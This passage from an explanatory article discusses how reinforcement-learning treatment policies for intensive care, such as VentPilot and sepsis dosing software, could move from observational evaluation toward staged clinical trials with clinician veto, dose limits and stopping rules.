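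Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations spent more days free of the ventilator, by 5.0 days in Seoul and 3.1 at the Mayo Clinic. The developers weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable, an improvement on the AI Clinician's unadjusted curves. But Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic and whose own group works on such methods, points out that agreement with the software may have been more common among patients whose lungs were easier to manage. She adds that nobody had assigned the patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

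Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also favoured VentPilot over the doctors, but this does not confirm the gain in ventilator-free days, because FQE measures something different and depends on the same records. The developers call for further clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

The gap extends beyond RL. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations which found that prospective trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. A few are in clinical or near-clinical use, including TREWS, which warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis. A warning system is easier to bring into use than a dosing policy because researchers can check its predictions against patients' outcomes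 without changing their treatment.

### Steps towards a randomised trial

Wang and colleagues' insulin study is a model for moving a sepsis policy towards use in patients, and the plans for XP1 and XP2 follow a similar order. Each step exposes patients to slightly more risk and tests something the previous step could not.

After a period in shadow mode, researchers could show the advice to doctors, who could still reject it. They would learn whether the doses make sense for real patients and how much time the software takes. They could also record each rejection and the reason, which would supply some of the bedside information missing from the training data.

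Letting doctors veto recommendations protects patients but makes a benefit harder to measure. The doctors prescribing insulin accepted nine recommendations in ten, whereas intensive-care clinicians in simulated cases often ignored the AI Clinician's advice. Suppose the software's doses would reduce mortality from 20% to 18%, but doctors accept only half of the recommendations that differ from their own plans. The reduction would shrink to about one percentage point, and a trial would need roughly four times as many patients to detect it.

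Limits on the dose are another safeguard. Gao and colleagues used the clinicians' usual setting as a ceiling. In sepsis, a ceiling alone would not be enough, because too little vasopressor can be as dangerous as too much. Researchers could restrict the software to doses that doctors commonly give to similar patients, and prevent sudden changes between steps.

If the software can change a doctor's dose by at most 10%, it is unlikely to do much harm, but any benefit will probably be too small to detect. Researchers could widen the limit gradually as evidence accumulates, but they would have to treat each wider version as a new policy, since good results with small adjustments do not show that large ones are safe.

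The final step is to randomly assign patients to treatment with or without the software's advice. Doctors who see the advice for some patients may let it influence how they treat the others, so researchers might randomly assign whole intensive care units instead. This would require still more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to receive similar care and have similar outcomes.

An independent committee could compare deaths in the two groups at set points and stop the trial if the software appeared harmful, much as investigators stopped OPTPRESS and the trial of the nitric oxide blocker. But stopping rules protect patients mainly against large harms, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about two percentage points between the death rates of two groups of 500.

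### How far safety stands in the way

Some experiments on sepsis dosing are clearly unacceptable. Researchers cannot let a program try all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor on patients in shock, the way Gao and colleagues tried different strengths of stimulation. They also cannot justify testing a dose that no doctor would give just because six past patients survived it.

The claim that sepsis policies cannot be safely trialled is too broad. ARISE FLUIDS compared two very different amounts of fluid when no one could reliably know beforehand which group would do better. A supervised trial of a finished policy would not obviously be more dangerous if the software's advice stayed within a similar range and doctors could overrule it.

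The size and cost of trials explain more of the delay when a policy's claimed gain is small, but they are a weak excuse when it is very large. If the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from 16% to 2%, a smaller reduction than its original score implied, a randomised trial of about 200 patients would probably show it. Anyone who believed the estimate had good reason to run such a trial, provided the earlier steps had found no serious faults.

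The harder obstacle is justifying the trial. An ethics committee needs some reason to think that patients who receive the software's advice will do at least as well as patients who don't. OPE alone is too unreliable to provide that reason, and a policy that passes expert review and hazard tests may still be worse than ordinary care.

Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by testing single recommendations instead of a whole policy. For example, in a group of patients with slightly low blood pressure, doctors tended to give a vasopressor, but two of Zhang and colleagues' three policies recommended waiting. A trial could randomly assign such patients to receive a vasopressor or to wait. Both options are already part of ordinary care, and the doctors would not need the software at the bedside.

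A trial could test the timing of vasopressin in the same way, with some patients starting the drug at the earlier point identified in the RL study and others when their doctors normally would. Trials like these would be slower than testing a complete policy and would miss any benefit that depends on a long series of coordinated doses. But a positive result would give doctors a rule they could understand and apply themselves, and a negative one would show which recommendation to remove from the software.
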